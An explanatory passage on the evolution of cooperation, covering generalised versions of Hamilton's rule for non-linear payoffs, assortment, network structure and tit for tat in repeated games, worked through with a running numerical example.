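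Van Veelen therefore derives a family of rules, one for each way in which behaviour can affect offspring numbers. With an extra payment d for two cooperators, the condition is

rb + r′d > c, where r′ = r + (1 − r)x

and x is the share of cooperators. In the example this gives 0.75 + 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.75x) > 1, so x must exceed one third. Now b, c and d stay constant, and only r′ depends on the population. If d is zero, Hamilton's rule returns. In van Veelen's view, biologists should stop testing whether Hamilton's rule holds and find out which version fits the trait they are studying.

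*Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) had reached a similar conclusion for groups, that Hamilton's rule holds exactly when payoffs are linear and a more general condition applies when they are not. A single b also cannot describe the trios of Sheng and colleagues (2026), in which contributions build on one another.

Non-linear payoffs also limit the claim that altruism needs assortment. Doncaster, Jackson and Watson (2013), in *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions*, show that altruism can evolve almost without assortment if defectors compete with each other. Suppose two defectors who meet in the running example fight and lose 2 each. A cooperator who meets a defector loses only 1, so rare cooperators do better than defectors. The prisoner's dilemma has become a snowdrift game.

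### Who meets whom and how they respond

Fletcher and Doebeli count tit for tat as a case of assortment between carriers of a cooperative strategy and the help they receive. The amount of assortment depends on how common tit for tat already is, so it cannot be determined from who meets whom alone. They acknowledge that their condition does not identify the biological mechanism behind the assortment, and they regard finding that mechanism as the real problem.

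For games between two strategies, Nowak and colleagues separate the effects of population structure, the update rule and mutation from the effect of the payoffs. In the earlier weak-selection condition σR + S > T + σP, the number σ depends on the first three but not on the payoffs. It is 1 in a large mixed population and (k + 1)/(k − 1) on a large network with k neighbours each under death-birth updating.

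Repetition changes the payoffs instead. When tit for tat meets constant defection, R is the total from the whole encounter, (b − c)/(1 − w), while S, T and P are −c, b and 0. In the running example, the condition becomes 2σ/(1 − w) > 4. Tit for tat needs more than two rounds on average in a mixed population, but only more than 1.2 on a network with four neighbours. Unconditional cooperators would fail on that network because b/c is below 4.
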